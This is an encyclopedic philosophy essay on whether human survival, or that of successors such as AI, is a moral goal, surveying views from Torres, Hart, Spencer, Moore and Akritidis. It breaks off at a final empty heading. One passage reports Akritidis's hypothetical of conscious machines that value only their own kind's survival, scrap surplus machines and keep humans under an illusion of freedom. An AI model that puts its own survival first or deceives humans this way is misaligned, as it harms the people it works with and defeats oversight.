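# Whether the survival of humanity, or of successors such as artificial intelligence, should count as a moral goal

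## What it means to make survival a moral goal

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the species *Homo sapiens*. A war or a plague that killed everyone would plainly be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of any more people would be bad in itself, apart from the deaths and the pain. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of the idea of extinction, points out that until the nineteenth century almost no one in the West thought humanity could end, since most people believed either in an unbreakable chain of created beings or in a divine plan that kept a place for humankind. On Torres's account, philosophers began to work through the range of possible views only around 2015. Some people have drawn the practical conclusion that humanity's survival is a moral goal, and a few call it the only one.

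We can clarify what this goal would mean by asking whether anything would have gone wrong if humanity died out because everyone alive had freely decided to have no children. In this imaginary case, no government or movement pressures them, and they never regret the decision. The last generation has planned well for its old age, lives comfortably, and dies of natural causes, although the very last survivor would be lonely unless we add details to prevent it. A little over a century after the decision, no humans are left.

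Philosophers have discussed cases similar to this one for decades. Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that gives each living person the best life open to them but also makes them infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, adds numbers. If the whole population takes the pill, each existing person has a wellbeing of 10 and nobody else is ever born. If many people refuse it, each existing person has a wellbeing of 8, and a great many later people have 10. Peter Singer asked much the same question about sterilisation by universal consent in a newspaper column, which the National Catholic Register's *George Orwell once said* quotes in order to condemn it. Singer observed that one could defend the plan on the ground that the living would be better off and no one worse off, "because there won't be anyone else to be worse off." In both versions, the living benefit from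 being the last generation. The case of voluntary childlessness removes that benefit, since people simply choose not to have children and their lives go about as well as they would have otherwise.

Extinction by this route would not require everyone to stop having children, since a birth rate that stayed below replacement for long enough would have the same result. The assumption that the last generation lives well is doubtful. Samuel Scheffler has argued that people who knew that no one would follow them would lose much of what gives their lives value. David Benatar, who thinks it wrong to have children at all, allows that the misery of a final generation might justify creating a few more people to soften the decline. If they are right about the psychology, the case as described is not very likely. It is still useful because it removes the suffering that anyone would object to in a disaster,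 so that the only remaining objection is to extinction itself.

People who feel that something has gone wrong might mean that the last generation had a moral reason to keep humanity going and ignored it. On that view, survival is a moral goal. The claim that survival is the *only* goal is much stronger, since it implies that relieving pain or gaining knowledge matters only as far as it helps people to last. Someone can believe that the childless generation failed at one important thing and did well at others. It is also unclear whose survival would have put matters right. If the last people had left intelligent machines behind them, some writers would deny that humanity had ended. Philosophers use "humanity" in many ways and have not settled on a meaning, as Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’*. Here it has its plain sense, *Homo sapiens*, unless otherwise stated.

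### Goals, constraints and kinds of value

A positive goal is a state of affairs that morality tells people to bring about or maintain, such as a world in which no child goes hungry. A constraint limits what people may do in pursuit of any goal. For example, they may not murder a rich man to pay for the children's food. The childless generation breaks no familiar constraint, since it doesn't kill, coerce or rob anyone. A critic who thinks it does wrong will therefore probably have to name a positive goal that it neglected. Constraints would also limit how that goal could be pursued. A government could keep the species going by forcing some of the last generation to bear children, but someone can regret the end of humanity and still think such force monstrous.

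A milder complaint is that the outcome is bad although no one did wrong. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes the two complaints. He asks whether it would be morally better for humanity to continue, and assumes that the answer is relevant to what people ought to do, but not that it is the only relevant consideration. An argument that extinction makes the world worse is therefore only part of the case for making survival a goal. The case must also connect the value of the outcome to what particular people have reason to do, which is difficult in the childless case because no single couple's decision ends the species.

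The goal also needs to be stated more exactly than "humanity should survive". Handfield points out in *A good exit* that, on the best evidence from cosmology and thermodynamics, the universe will support life for only a finite time, so the alternative to extinction is always later extinction. Mogensen's version of the question allows for this. He compares complete histories of the world that share the actual past and differ in whether human beings die out by some chosen date, such as a century or so from now. He leaves open what happens after that date, so people must judge the longer history by how well they expect it to go. Whether human history as a whole was worth having is a separate question, since someone who thinks it was might still be content for it to end.

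Survival could have final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, or instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable because of what it leads to or makes possible. Aspirin, for example, has only instrumental value because it brings freedom from pain, which plausibly has final value. If someone is troubled by the empty world because nobody will make music again, they value survival instrumentally, as a condition of there being music. A surviving population that had given up music for good would not answer their worry. Someone who instead mourns humanity as one might mourn a species of whale, without asking what the whales were for, takes humanity to have final value. Handfield's list of possible reasons for prolonging the species treats a longer existence being good in itself separately from its being useful for something other than anyone's welfare. His list also includes making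 some individuals' lives better than they would otherwise have been, and creating people who would benefit from existing.

Reasons can also be impartial or partial. An impartial reason does not depend on who someone is or what they are attached to. For example, any passer-by has a reason to help a stranger's child who is in trouble in a pond. A partial reason comes from a person's own attachments, as when a father has reason to attend his daughter's school concert instead of a better one across town. Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species are partial and arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. People who have spent their lives building a school of painting or a political movement need successors to carry it on, and lose something if there are none.

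But some generation has to be last, and will suffer that loss whenever it comes. James Lenman, whom Handfield quotes, remarks that from an impersonal standpoint it "makes no very obvious difference" when this happens, given that it will happen sometime. Handfield argues, however, that delay at any given point would benefit the people who would otherwise be last, while the people who would be last instead would not have existed without the delay. He also concedes that his label is partly a convenience, since a minimally benevolent outsider would want those people's projects to flourish too.

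The childless generation in the opening case seems to lack the attachments that partial reasons depend on, or to have let them go. If every reason for survival were partial, it is hard to see how anyone could fault these people. Those who love humanity's future could still be morally required to act on that love, but survival would not be a moral goal for those who don't. A survival goal that bound everyone, including people content to be the last, would need impartial support.

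### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the condition that follows. Most discussions of extinction conflate the two. The distinction parallels the one between dying and being dead. A person can fear a painful death but feel nothing about not existing afterwards, or can dread both.

Handfield argues that the suffering involved in going extinct gives no reason to prefer a longer run for the species over a shorter one. If runaway climate change finished off humanity through famine, epidemics and war, there would be every reason to spare the last generation that experience. But this is a reason to give those people better lives, and it would be just as strong if they were not the last. Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and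 too soon. Extinction seems to differ in that nobody outlives those who die. In the childless case, the process of going extinct is stipulated to be harmless, so the verdict depends entirely on what one thinks of the condition afterwards.

Almost everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres sorts views on extinction into three positions by what they add to this claim.

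On *equivalence views*, the badness of extinction consists entirely in the badness of going extinct, and the word "extinction" only marks the point at which the number of casualties can rise no higher. Nothing has gone wrong in the childless case, then, since no one suffered or died early. Torres defends a qualified version of this position. People who hold it need not be indifferent to extinction. Nearly all the ways humanity might plausibly end in the near future would be violent and unwanted, and an equivalence theorist can call them the worst catastrophes possible and work hard to prevent them. But the theorist objects to the killing and misery, and has no objection to an extinction that involves neither.

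Holders of *further-loss views* think that being extinct is bad as well. They disagree about what is lost. Suggestions include the happiness of people who would have lived, the arts and sciences, and the only creatures known to act for moral reasons. On any of these accounts, something bad happens in the childless case even if the last people die gently. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick found nothing wrong with celibacy as such, yet called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jeff McMahan, whose view Roberts examines, ranks human extinction as the worst practically possible outcome. Despite the cheerful tone of his sterilisation column, Singer later wrote with Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations. But someone could hold a further-loss view, think the losses modest, and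 regard the childless ending as only a pity.

*Pro-extinctionists* hold that it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to continue. Some think that life contains too much suffering, others that human beings do too much damage to the rest of nature. Most hope for something close to extinction through childlessness. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people choose not to have children. The motto of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmentalist group, is "May we live long and die out". Nearly all pro-extinctionists accept ordinary moral constraints on how they pursue their goal and would condemn a massacre as firmly as anyone else. They also need not think that a world without people would be good, and some claim only that humanity's continuing would be worse.

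Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph. A catastrophe kills more and more people over the course of a week, and a line shows how bad things have become. All three theorists can draw the same rising line until only one person remains. When that person dies, the equivalence theorist's line goes flat. The further-loss theorist's line jumps, slightly or enormously, depending on how much that theorist thinks has been lost. The pro-extinctionist's line turns down. On the same graph, the childless case has no early deaths, so the line stays at zero for the whole century and the three theorists' lines diverge only at the end.

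Roberts divides the field in a similar way but asks a narrower question. She compares two worlds in which the same existing people are equally well off, at 10 each. Only one of the worlds also contains additional people, who live at 10 too. Antinatalists rank that world as worse, and pronatalists such as McMahan rank it as better. Roberts defends what she calls restricted neutrality, according to which neither world is better, provided that no available alternative would have given the additional people still better lives. She adds the proviso because she thinks that creating people can go wrong even when they are happy, for instance if they could have been happier. She would not regret the childless world on behalf of the unborn. Since her comparison varies only how many people live and how well, it does not capture the view of someone who is untroubled by the missing lives but grieves over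 the unfinished science. Torres's category of further loss includes both complaints.

These positions about what is good and bad have different implications for survival as a goal. An equivalence theorist can call for almost all the measures that a defender of survival would, from disarmament to pandemic defences, but would justify them as ways to prevent suffering and early death. A further-loss theorist can make survival a goal even if no one would suffer from extinction, but must then say what would be lost. Other happy beings could in principle make up for a loss of happy lives, but not for the loss of humanity if humanity itself had final value.

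## The argument that survival is morality's only positive goal

Someone who thinks that the childless generation lost something of value can make survival one moral goal among several. To make it the only one, they must also explain why happiness, justice and freedom don't qualify. The argument might run as follows:

1. Most moral rules forbid things, and so give people nothing to aim at.
2. Rival aims such as happiness, justice and freedom reflect evolved or local tastes.
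3. Every aim needs someone alive to pursue it.
4. Whatever does not aim at survival disappears.
5. Therefore, survival is the only positive goal.

This argument is a reconstruction, because no single author seems to have stated all of it. Premises 1 and 2 rule out positive goals other than survival. They are equally consistent with the view that morality consists entirely of constraints, so premises 3 and 4 are needed to show that survival is a goal at all. Premise 4 is a claim about natural selection, and whether selection can set a standard of value is a separate question.

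Several writers accept parts of the argument. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives some support to premise 1 in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. He observes that the requirements common to law and morality are mostly forbearances, such as refraining from violence, and that people usually phrase them as prohibitions, but he does not infer that morality has no aims.

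An online essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, draws on premises 3 and 4. The orthogonality thesis holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Its defenders often add that existing is a sub-goal of any other goal, since a machine whose goal is to make paper clips, for example, must exist to make them. The essay claims instead that existing is the one ultimate goal of any agent. Bach Ho similarly concludes that the ultimate end of living things is "to survive and only to survive". But Ho means that each organism's end is its own survival, which doesn't obviously give anyone a reason to keep humanity going after their own death.

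### The survival of "our kind"

Christopher Akritidis comes closest to making the whole argument in *The end of dogma*, an unfinished manuscript he has put online. He thinks secular thinkers have failed to agree on a morality that could replace religious dogma, and that most people won't give up dogma for a choice of competing theories. He proposes that secular thinkers agree on immortality, which he defines as "survival ad infinitum of our kind". "Our kind" can mean anything from a single person to the universe, and he holds that its survival outranks every other consideration whatever it means.

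He argues against rival aims on evolutionary grounds. He says happiness evolved as feedback on how well an organism is surviving and reproducing. People like sweet tastes, for example, because sugar is an important source of energy. He thinks people have mistaken happiness, love, justice and freedom for ends when they were always means to survival. In his version of premise 3, a hedonist, who cares only about pleasure, should prefer more years of it to fewer and so should want to live forever. Even someone in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies constant pleasure, would need someone outside to protect the machine. On premise 4, he writes that anything that fails to maximise its chance of survival will eventually go extinct and so become irrelevant.

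Akritidis derives much of familiar morality from this starting point. He imagines an ecosystem of roses, orchids, bees and moths. If bees visit only roses and moths visit only orchids, a disease that kills one species also causes the loss of a second, which is half the ecosystem. If both insects visit both flowers, the same disease kills only the species it infects. He concludes that a group lasts longer if it contains many kinds of people with many ties between them, so it should protect free thought and resist intolerance as a means to survival.

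Akritidis's theory only partly restores the constraints that most people recognise. He accepts the temporary use of indoctrination and force against intolerance, and regards limits on births as a rational policy for a society whose richer members no longer age. Under his theory, such methods are wrong only if they make survival less likely. To show what the goal looks like without human sentiment, he imagines conscious machines that value only the survival of their own kind. They would scrap surplus machines when resources ran short, and would keep humans under an illusion of freedom for as long as humans were useful. He doubts that machines would reason this way, and thinks such an ethic too simple for human beings. But human beings escape it only because they have other attachments, which his theory ranks below survival.

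Akritidis, posting as Christopher A (2018), asked the members of a philosophy forum to criticize his theory in *Immortality as a candidate for baseline rational moral consensus*. One member, andrewk, described it as a form of consequentialism, the family of views that judge actions by their results. He said the result that matters in this theory is the quantity of life in a chosen group, not its quality. He compared the theory to the novelist Ayn Rand's philosophy, which seems to treat survival as the highest good. Akritidis accepted the general classification but rejected the comparison, since he wants limits on private wealth and power. Another member, Christoffer, thought people were more likely to agree on wellbeing. Heiko objected that species survive by adapting, and that aiming at immortality could only get in the way. If that is right, the opposite of premise 4 is true, because the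 lineages that last would be the ones that aim at something else.

A member called Blue Lux thought it absurd to say that the purpose of all life is immortality. Christopher A challenged Blue Lux to name another purpose that neither derived from a trait that had helped the species survive nor had been invented to soothe the fear of death. Blue Lux answered that life has no absolute purpose. Christopher A then conceded that he could probably drop his remarks about meaning and purpose and keep only the claim about what people ought to do.

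The most persistent critic, gurugeorge, argued that "our kind" isn't arbitrary, because people need a common culture and a means of communication before they can act as a group. Christopher A answered that all humans already have enough in common to count as one group, and the exchange turned to how much diversity a group can hold. A deeper problem with an arbitrary boundary is that "survival" can then mean different goals, such as continuing one's family line or continuing conscious life. In the manuscript, Akritidis says that even a racist group has every right to strive for the immortality of its own members alone, although the wider society's laws must protect everyone. He prefers a definition that includes all humans because he thinks it would probably give humanity the best chance of surviving, but that reason only matters to someone who already cares whether humanity survives.

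Gerald McNerney (2024), a former member of the US House of Representatives, makes a less stark proposal in *An ethical norm of long-term human survival with universal dignity*. He wants societies to adopt the long-term survival of the human race with individual dignity as a fundamental principle. He thinks governments, religions and corporations should be responsible for it because they have the organisation and money to affect the distant future. Governments, for example, should adopt the principles of just war and forbid institutions to teach that any class of people is superior.

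The words "with individual dignity" make dignity matter in addition to survival, whether as a second goal or as a constraint on the pursuit of survival. If survival were the only goal, dignity would matter only when it helped people survive, and it doesn't always. Hart points out that to survive, a society must protect some of its members from violence and theft, but not necessarily all. Slave-owning societies have lasted while the masters respected one another and treated the slaves as objects. Someone who rejects such a society, however long it might last, agrees with McNerney and not with premise 5.

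### Duties to help and evolved tastes

Even if most moral rules forbid things (premise 1), a few rules that require people to bring something about are enough to give morality other goals. For example, parents ought to feed their children, and a strong swimmer ought to help someone drowning nearby. Hart's own account of the rules every society needs includes a rule that people keep their promises, and people often promise to do things, not just to refrain from them.

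A defender of survival might answer that these duties all serve survival, because they keep people alive or keep a society working. This is plausible for the drowning man, but much less so for a nurse who relieves the pain of someone with a few days to live. Her patient will not live longer, and humanity's prospects are much the same whether she comes or not. She still seems to have a duty to help him, and its goal is his comfort. The defender could say that her kindness supports a general habit of care that helps societies last, but this gets her reason wrong. She would have just as much reason to relieve his pain if that habit made no difference to anyone's survival.

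Premise 2 may contain some sound biology, but the same kind of evolutionary explanation applies to the wish to survive, perhaps more directly, since an animal that made no effort to avoid death would tend to leave few offspring. Akritidis calls the fear of death the most important innate drive behind human endeavours, and he thinks a conscious machine might lack any drive to preserve itself. The wish to survive therefore fails the test he set for rival purposes in his reply to Blue Lux, and if an evolved origin discredits those purposes, it also discredits survival as an aim.

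He concedes that no one can rationally prove that everyone ought to pursue immortality, and he is looking only for a goal on which creatures like us could agree. He could therefore reply that an evolved origin is an advantage, because people are more likely to agree on what they share by nature. But he also says that the feeling of pleasure is innate in humans, so people might agree on happiness for the same reason. He can't use evolution both to reject happiness and to recommend survival. Local variation doesn't separate the two aims either, because ideas about whose survival matters differ between societies, just as ideas of justice do.

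Evolution may explain how people came to have their tastes, but it doesn't tell us what reasons they have now. So even if the other tastes evolved to serve survival, and not the other way round, that alone would not show that survival is special. A man who orders cake because he enjoys it isn't mistaken about his reason, although he enjoys it partly because a liking for sugar helped his ancestors. If he learned that the cake would do nothing for his survival, he would not conclude that he had been wrong to enjoy it.

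### From precondition to goal

Premise 3 looks safer, since a composer who dies tonight will not finish her symphony. But some aims can be fulfilled when no one is alive, even if people must be alive to pursue them. A conservationist who wants a forest to recover from logging could get what he wants in a world without people, and so could someone whose only aim is an end to suffering. The premise also doesn't show that people should survive forever, since a project that takes fifty years needs them for only fifty years.

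Even if every aim did require humanity to continue, it would follow only that survival had instrumental value for everyone with an aim, not that it had final value. Everyone who pursues an aim also needs breathable air and drinkable water, but that does not make air and water final goals. People want air because they suffocate without it, and if they could live just as well without breathing, they would lose nothing by giving it up.

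The same inference also yields more than one goal. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) starts from the requisites for human existence and derives five values that the designers of AI systems could aim at: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. Each of these may be sensible to protect, but an inference that leads to education and truth as well as survival does not show that survival is the only thing worth pursuing.

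One of Akritidis's own examples shows someone valuing survival as a means to happiness. A husband cares only about himself and his wife, and wants them both to be happy. Since she would be very sad if he died first, he takes good care of himself. Akritidis uses the case to argue, against Epicurus, that a person can rationally care about what happens after his own death. The husband is rational, but he wants to survive for the sake of his wife's happiness, and he would lose that reason if she would be happier without him.

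A goal can also conflict with its preconditions. Thomas Aquinas remarked that if a captain's highest duty were to preserve his ship, he would keep it in port forever. A sunken ship delivers no cargo, so the captain has reason to maintain the hull and avoid storms, but to deliver the cargo he must go to sea, which is more dangerous than staying in port. People who value survival as a means can accept some risk to it for the sake of what makes it worthwhile. If survival were the only positive goal, people could accept a risk to it only to avoid a greater one.

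### Agreement between people with different values

A defender could drop the claim that survival is the only thing of final value and argue instead that it is the one goal people with different values can share. *Existential risk as common cause*, posted under the name technicalities (2018), develops this idea. Someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living could spend her days in galleries, or earn money in finance and give it to artists. But extinction would end all experience of art, so she also has reason to reduce the risk of extinction. The argument works equally well for friendship, knowledge or democracy.

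The same reasoning applies to less attractive values. The post reproduces Caspar Oesterheld's list of well over a hundred things that people might value for their own sake, which includes envy, greed and racism. Someone who wants racism to flourish needs people to exist, and so has a reason to prevent extinction. This adds to the number of people who want humanity to survive, but it doesn't show that survival is good, because a reason for wanting survival is only as good as the value behind it.

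This agreement could matter a great deal in practice. Neighbours might all want the council to repair a road, one to reach the hospital and another to sell vegetables in town. They can campaign together without settling whose purpose is better. But none of them would say that the road was the only thing that mattered, and they may fall out if the council proposes to pay for it by closing the school. People who want humanity to survive for different reasons will likewise disagree about what to sacrifice for it. Even if everyone needs survival, that isn't enough to show that it deserves priority. As technicalities recognises, extinction must also be fairly likely fairly soon, and people must be able to do something about it.

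The argument also doesn't apply to some people, many of whom technicalities lists. Some put their duties to those close to them above any number of distant others. Others think that morality tells them to honour values rather than promote them. Such a person can honour honesty by telling the truth, without trying to increase the amount of honesty in the world, and extinction would not make what they said any less honest. The argument doesn't apply to pro-extinctionists either. Besides the familiar complaint about damage to nature, *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* sets out a more speculative worry, that future humans might build missiles able to destroy whole planets that harbour life. Someone who values living things in general could accept every step of the reasoning about art and still conclude that what they value is safer without us.

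Agreement on survival would also settle less than Akritidis hopes. He describes a family at a time when treatments can prevent ageing but are expensive. Mary can pay for three people. She wants to treat herself and her two children, Heather and John, and leave out her husband Steve because he doesn't share her genes. Heather insists on treatment for her father. John refuses treatment for himself and wants the money to go to his daughter. Akritidis offers several possible compromises, and Mary will probably have to accept one. They all want their family to survive, but that shared goal can't resolve their quarrel, which is about whom they love and what they owe one another.

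### Survival as something that morals presuppose

Hart gives survival a special status without calling it the only good. He starts from the contingent fact that most people, most of the time, want to go on living, even in great misery. He argues that this wish is reflected in the language we use to describe the world, and that without it, concepts such as danger, harm, need and cure would have to change. He adds that anyone who asks how people should live together has to assume that they intend to live, since the question concerns "social arrangements for continued existence, not … those of a suicide club".

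He then adds some obvious facts about human beings: they are vulnerable to attack and roughly equal in strength, their altruism is limited, resources are scarce, and they do not always understand their long-term interests or have the willpower to act on them. If such creatures want to live, they need rules against violence, some form of property, a way to make promises binding, and organised sanctions against people who would take the benefits of the rules but break them. Hart calls this the minimum content of natural law, the traditional doctrine that human reason can discover principles of right conduct. The rules depend on these facts. In an earlier article he imagined people with shells like giant land crabs, who could extract food from the air. They would have much less need for a ban on violence or for rules to protect their crops.

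Each step of the argument depends on the condition "given survival as an aim". For this reason Paul Cliteur reads Hart as adopting survival as a hypothesis and not as an absolute norm, and relates Hart's position to Kant's hypothetical imperative, an instruction that applies to people who have a certain end. Even if every step is sound, the argument doesn't show that anyone ought to aim at survival, still less that survival is the only aim worth having, just as good directions to Rome don't show that anyone ought to go there.

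The Italian legal philosopher Enrico Maestri, in *Survival and the Law*, tries to draw a stronger conclusion from the same material. He argues that the need to live is both a biological fact and a norm, so that no gap remains between fact and value, and he concludes that human life is the ultimate value. Hart explicitly declines to take this step. He says that calling survival a human goal may mean only that people want to live, and that this could have been otherwise. He adds that the classical tradition treated survival as only the lowest layer of the human good, above which Aristotle placed the cultivation of the intellect and Aquinas the knowledge of God. Hart leaves out such additions because they are open to dispute. In the earlier article, which Maestri quotes, Hart explains that above the minimum, people's purposes in society are "too conflicting and varying" to support a similar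 argument. But people can have purposes that others dispute, and Hart does not claim that these further purposes are worthless.

The survival that interests Hart also differs from the survival of humanity. His rules allow people who are alive at the same time to go on living together. The childless generation could follow all of these rules and want to live as long as they comfortably can. Humanity would still end with them, even though they are not a suicide club. Maestri counts the continuation of the species as part of survival, but that goal does not follow from individuals' desire to stay alive.

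### Survival and the chance to learn what is good

Extinction is also irreversible. If no one yet knows what is most worth pursuing, later generations may find out and act on what they learn, but only if humanity survives. This argument can appeal even to someone who is unsure whether humanity deserves to continue, as Akritidis admits he is, because people who go on for now can still stop later. It is weaker for someone who thinks the suffering in the meantime is very great, since waiting for an answer would prolong it.

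Survival keeps these options open only under certain conditions. A population that had given up inquiry, or whose rulers had suppressed it, could last a million years without learning anything about what is good. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the principle that avoiding existential catastrophe should be the overriding priority for anyone who wants to improve the long-term future. They warn that early choices, such as the values built into transformative AI and the design of the first global institutions, can fix much of the future's value even if humanity avoids catastrophe. If they are right, people who want to keep options open must protect more than survival, and might sometimes have to accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to avoid being locked into bad values.

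The hope of learning what is good also fits badly with the conclusion it is meant to support. Future people might discover that some kinds of knowledge or love are worth more than surviving longer, or even that humanity should come to a gentle end. Someone who wants to keep the question open has to allow for these answers. If survival were the only positive goal, people could still learn how to survive longer, but they would have nothing more to learn about what to aim for.

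## Whether evolution makes survival the standard of value

Every ancestor of every creature alive today lived long enough to reproduce. Darwin's theory of natural selection explains how populations come to suit their surroundings. Organisms vary, offspring inherit many of the variations, and some variations help organisms survive and breed. If thick fur helps foxes through cold winters, the share of foxes with thick fur will grow over the generations. Desires and habits can spread in the same way. Because everything alive seems to be a product of this process, survival can look like the purpose of life, and premise 4, that whatever does not aim at survival disappears, can look like a claim about how we should live.

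The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members gave up sex and marriage, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth-century United States and have almost died out. Selection helps to explain why most people want sex and love their children. It also gave reason to predict that a sect without children would dwindle once converts stopped coming. But neither point shows that the Shakers were wrong to value celibacy, unless selection also shows which values are right. Several writers have defended the claim that it does, or something close to it, but they disagree about what it is that survives.

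### Herbert Spencer and "more evolved" conduct

Herbert Spencer, the best-known evolutionary moralist of the Victorian period, argued in *The Data of Ethics* that ethics studies the form that conduct takes in the last stages of its evolution. He thought that as people grow more numerous and have to live closer together, they fight less and cooperate more, and that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it moves in this direction. He called acts good if they tended to promote life, in oneself or in others, and bad if they tended towards death. On his theory, the thing to preserve and increase is the quantity of life rather than any particular species. He measured this quantity "in breadth as well as in length", so a short, active life could presumably contain more of it than a long, dull one.

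G. E. Moore, in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), objects that Spencer leaves out the most important step. Spencer argues at length that cooperative conduct is more evolved than fighting, then claims to have shown that it is better. Nothing in Darwin's theory connects being more evolved with being better. "Survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive, and conditions determine which those are. Moore points out that if the earth gradually cooled, the same theory could explain how a species we think far inferior to us had outlived us. Anyone who treated survival as a mark of merit would have to say that lichen, if it outlived us, was better than us.

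Spencer's answer gives up survival as the standard. He says life is good only if it brings more agreeable feeling than disagreeable. If pleasure is the standard, more evolved conduct is better only when it produces more pleasure, and Moore notes that a small amount of very happy life could contain more pleasure than a vast amount that was barely worth living. Yet Spencer also seems to prefer more life to less when the total pleasure is the same. If so, he must think the quantity of life matters for its own sake, a claim he never argued for.

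David Hume described this kind of missing step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that moral writers begin with statements about what is the case and then pass, without warning, to statements about what people ought to do. He thought they should explain how the second kind could follow from the first. Facts can still matter to moral arguments when combined with a premise about value. The fact that unvaccinated children are more likely to catch measles gives parents a reason to vaccinate, given that they ought to protect their children. The claim that whatever does not aim at survival disappears also needs such a premise, perhaps that it is bad to disappear, but that is what a defender of survival was supposed to prove.

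Moore thinks that "good" stands for a simple quality that no one can define. Anyone who defines it as a natural property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved, commits what he calls the naturalistic fallacy. His test is whether we can still sensibly ask if a thing with that property is good. For example, even if we define health as the normal state of an organism, it is an open question whether the normal is always good, because Shakespeare's gifts were not normal.

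This test is less secure than Hume's point. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was, so goodness might also turn out to be fitness for survival. But chemists had evidence that H₂O explained how water behaves. Anyone who equates goodness with fitness for survival would need similar evidence, and much of the evidence is against this view. People call music good without asking whether it helped anyone's ancestors survive, and they call jealousy bad even if it helped their ancestors survive.

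Moore allows evolution some part in ethics. Someone may believe that evolution has been progress on the whole, or that more evolved conduct is usually better, but they must first find out by other means what is better. People can also learn from biology what they can achieve and how. Moore calls this a "humble, ancillary" role, and complains that writers who link evolution to ethics rarely settle for it.

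### Survival "in the most general sense"

The cyberneticians Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin knew of these objections when they tried to build a complete philosophy on evolution and systems theory. In *Ethics* (2000), on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Turchin accept that no one can derive values from facts about nature, and that people are free to choose their own goals. They add that natural selection will eliminate people whose goals are incompatible with survival. No law of nature forbids suicide, they say, but the world will go on without those who commit it, and they will soon be forgotten. They conclude that anyone who wants to avoid this fate has to do everything possible to maximise survival.

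This argument is more careful than Spencer's, since it addresses only people who want to last. But its conclusion is too strong even for them. To avoid elimination, they need goals that are compatible with survival, and many such goals don't promote it. People have played chess for well over a thousand years, and it didn't have to help them survive, as long as it did so little harm that there were always more people to learn it. Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands, because selection removes goals that do enough harm to the people who hold them and can leave many others in place.

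*Evolutionary Values* (2001), by Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin on Principia Cybernetica Web, takes survival "in the most general sense" as the primary value. To account for reproduction, it redefines this value as fitness, the probability that our genes or memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another) will still be around in future generations. It then introduces the Red Queen Principle, which holds that those who stop innovating eventually lose to competitors who don't. From this the three writers infer that the ultimate good is the continuation of evolution itself. Heylighen and Turchin also hope for "cybernetic immortality", in which the organisation of a mind would outlast its brain, perhaps in a system that joined brains to computers.

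The continuation of evolution, the survival of humanity, and the survival of a person's genes or ideas are different goals. If humanity died out, bacteria would continue to evolve. A woman's genes could survive in descendants who rejected her beliefs, while other people's children adopted them. Heylighen and Turchin describe the conflict between the survival of individuals, societies and the planet as the main remaining problem for their ethics. Appealing to survival in general can't settle such a conflict, because people defending any of the three can make the same appeal.

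The project's comparison of fitness with happiness has a similar weakness. Heylighen and his colleagues imagine a mass distribution of opioid drugs that makes everyone perfectly happy for the moment but that no society could sustain. They say evolutionary values would lead us to reject it, but anyone who cared about long-term happiness would reject it too. A better test would be a choice between a way of life that kept people happy for a million years and a grim one with slightly better odds of lasting. They expect fitness and happiness to agree most of the time, since they regard happiness as a sign that people are meeting their evolved needs. But contraception routinely separates happiness from genetic fitness by letting people enjoy sex without having children.

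### What selection acts on

Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin write that natural selection can be seen as striving to maximise survival or fitness, and that it therefore has an implicit value. This can only be a figure of speech. A gardener's sieve holds back stones and lets soil through, but it has no preference for stones, and the fact that it retains them does not show that they are better than soil.

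Even if selection had an aim, that aim would not be the survival of humanity. Selection favors traits that help organisms leave more offspring, whether or not those traits help them survive. Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, because salmon that put everything into a single spawning left more young than those that held something back. A trait can also spread within a species while making the species more likely to die out. Principia Cybernetica Web itself traces greed, jealousy and aggression to selection that worked on genes and not on humanity as a whole. By the standard of selection, a man would do better to father hundreds of children as a sperm donor than to spend his life preventing pandemics, but few people would think that the morally better choice.

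### Survival as the end of each organism

Ho (2017), in *Survival is the Ultimate End*, avoids some of these difficulties by not relying on natural selection. Ho argues against neo-Aristotelians, who think that each living thing has a good of its own that depends on its species. On their view, a rabbit does well if it has four legs, eats grass and cares for its young as rabbits do. Ho imagines a rabbit called Mrs. Muff who grows wings. If the wings help her find food more quickly, they are good for her, even though they violate the norms of her species. Ho infers that her good does not consist in meeting those norms.

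Ho then imagines that a single organism, without feelings, comes into existence in an otherwise empty universe, with no species to belong to and no one to help or mate with. Ho thinks it still has an end, because it is alive, and that this end must be to keep itself going. Adding stars or planets would not change this end, so Ho concludes that nothing outside an organism affects what its end is. On this view, reproducing and helping others are good for an organism only when they help it survive. By survival, Ho means the process by which a living thing sustains itself, whatever form that process takes. There is no limit to how well this process can go, so Ho is not saying that organisms should settle for bare subsistence.

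An organism in the empty universe has nothing else to care about, so it is not surprising that only survival is left. Someone alone in the universe could not be a good friend, but it doesn't follow that, once there are other people, friendship is only a way of staying alive. Ho replies in effect that survival is the model for every other end, because an organism has this end whatever its surroundings. But even if an organism always has this end, it can have others too, and survival need not be what gives them their point. Survival could instead get its point from another end, as in Moore's remark that life may be worth living only because it enables us to study metaphysics.

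On Ho's view, the childless generation neglected nothing, since they looked after themselves and lived to old age. Spencer could object that they left less life in the world than they might have, provided that the extra life would have been pleasant. Heylighen and his colleagues could object that the generation's genes died out, but perhaps not that its memes did, if machines carried them on. None of these writers gives *Homo sapiens* a special place. Each would accept something else instead, and Ho gives the species no weight at all.

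### Cultural drift

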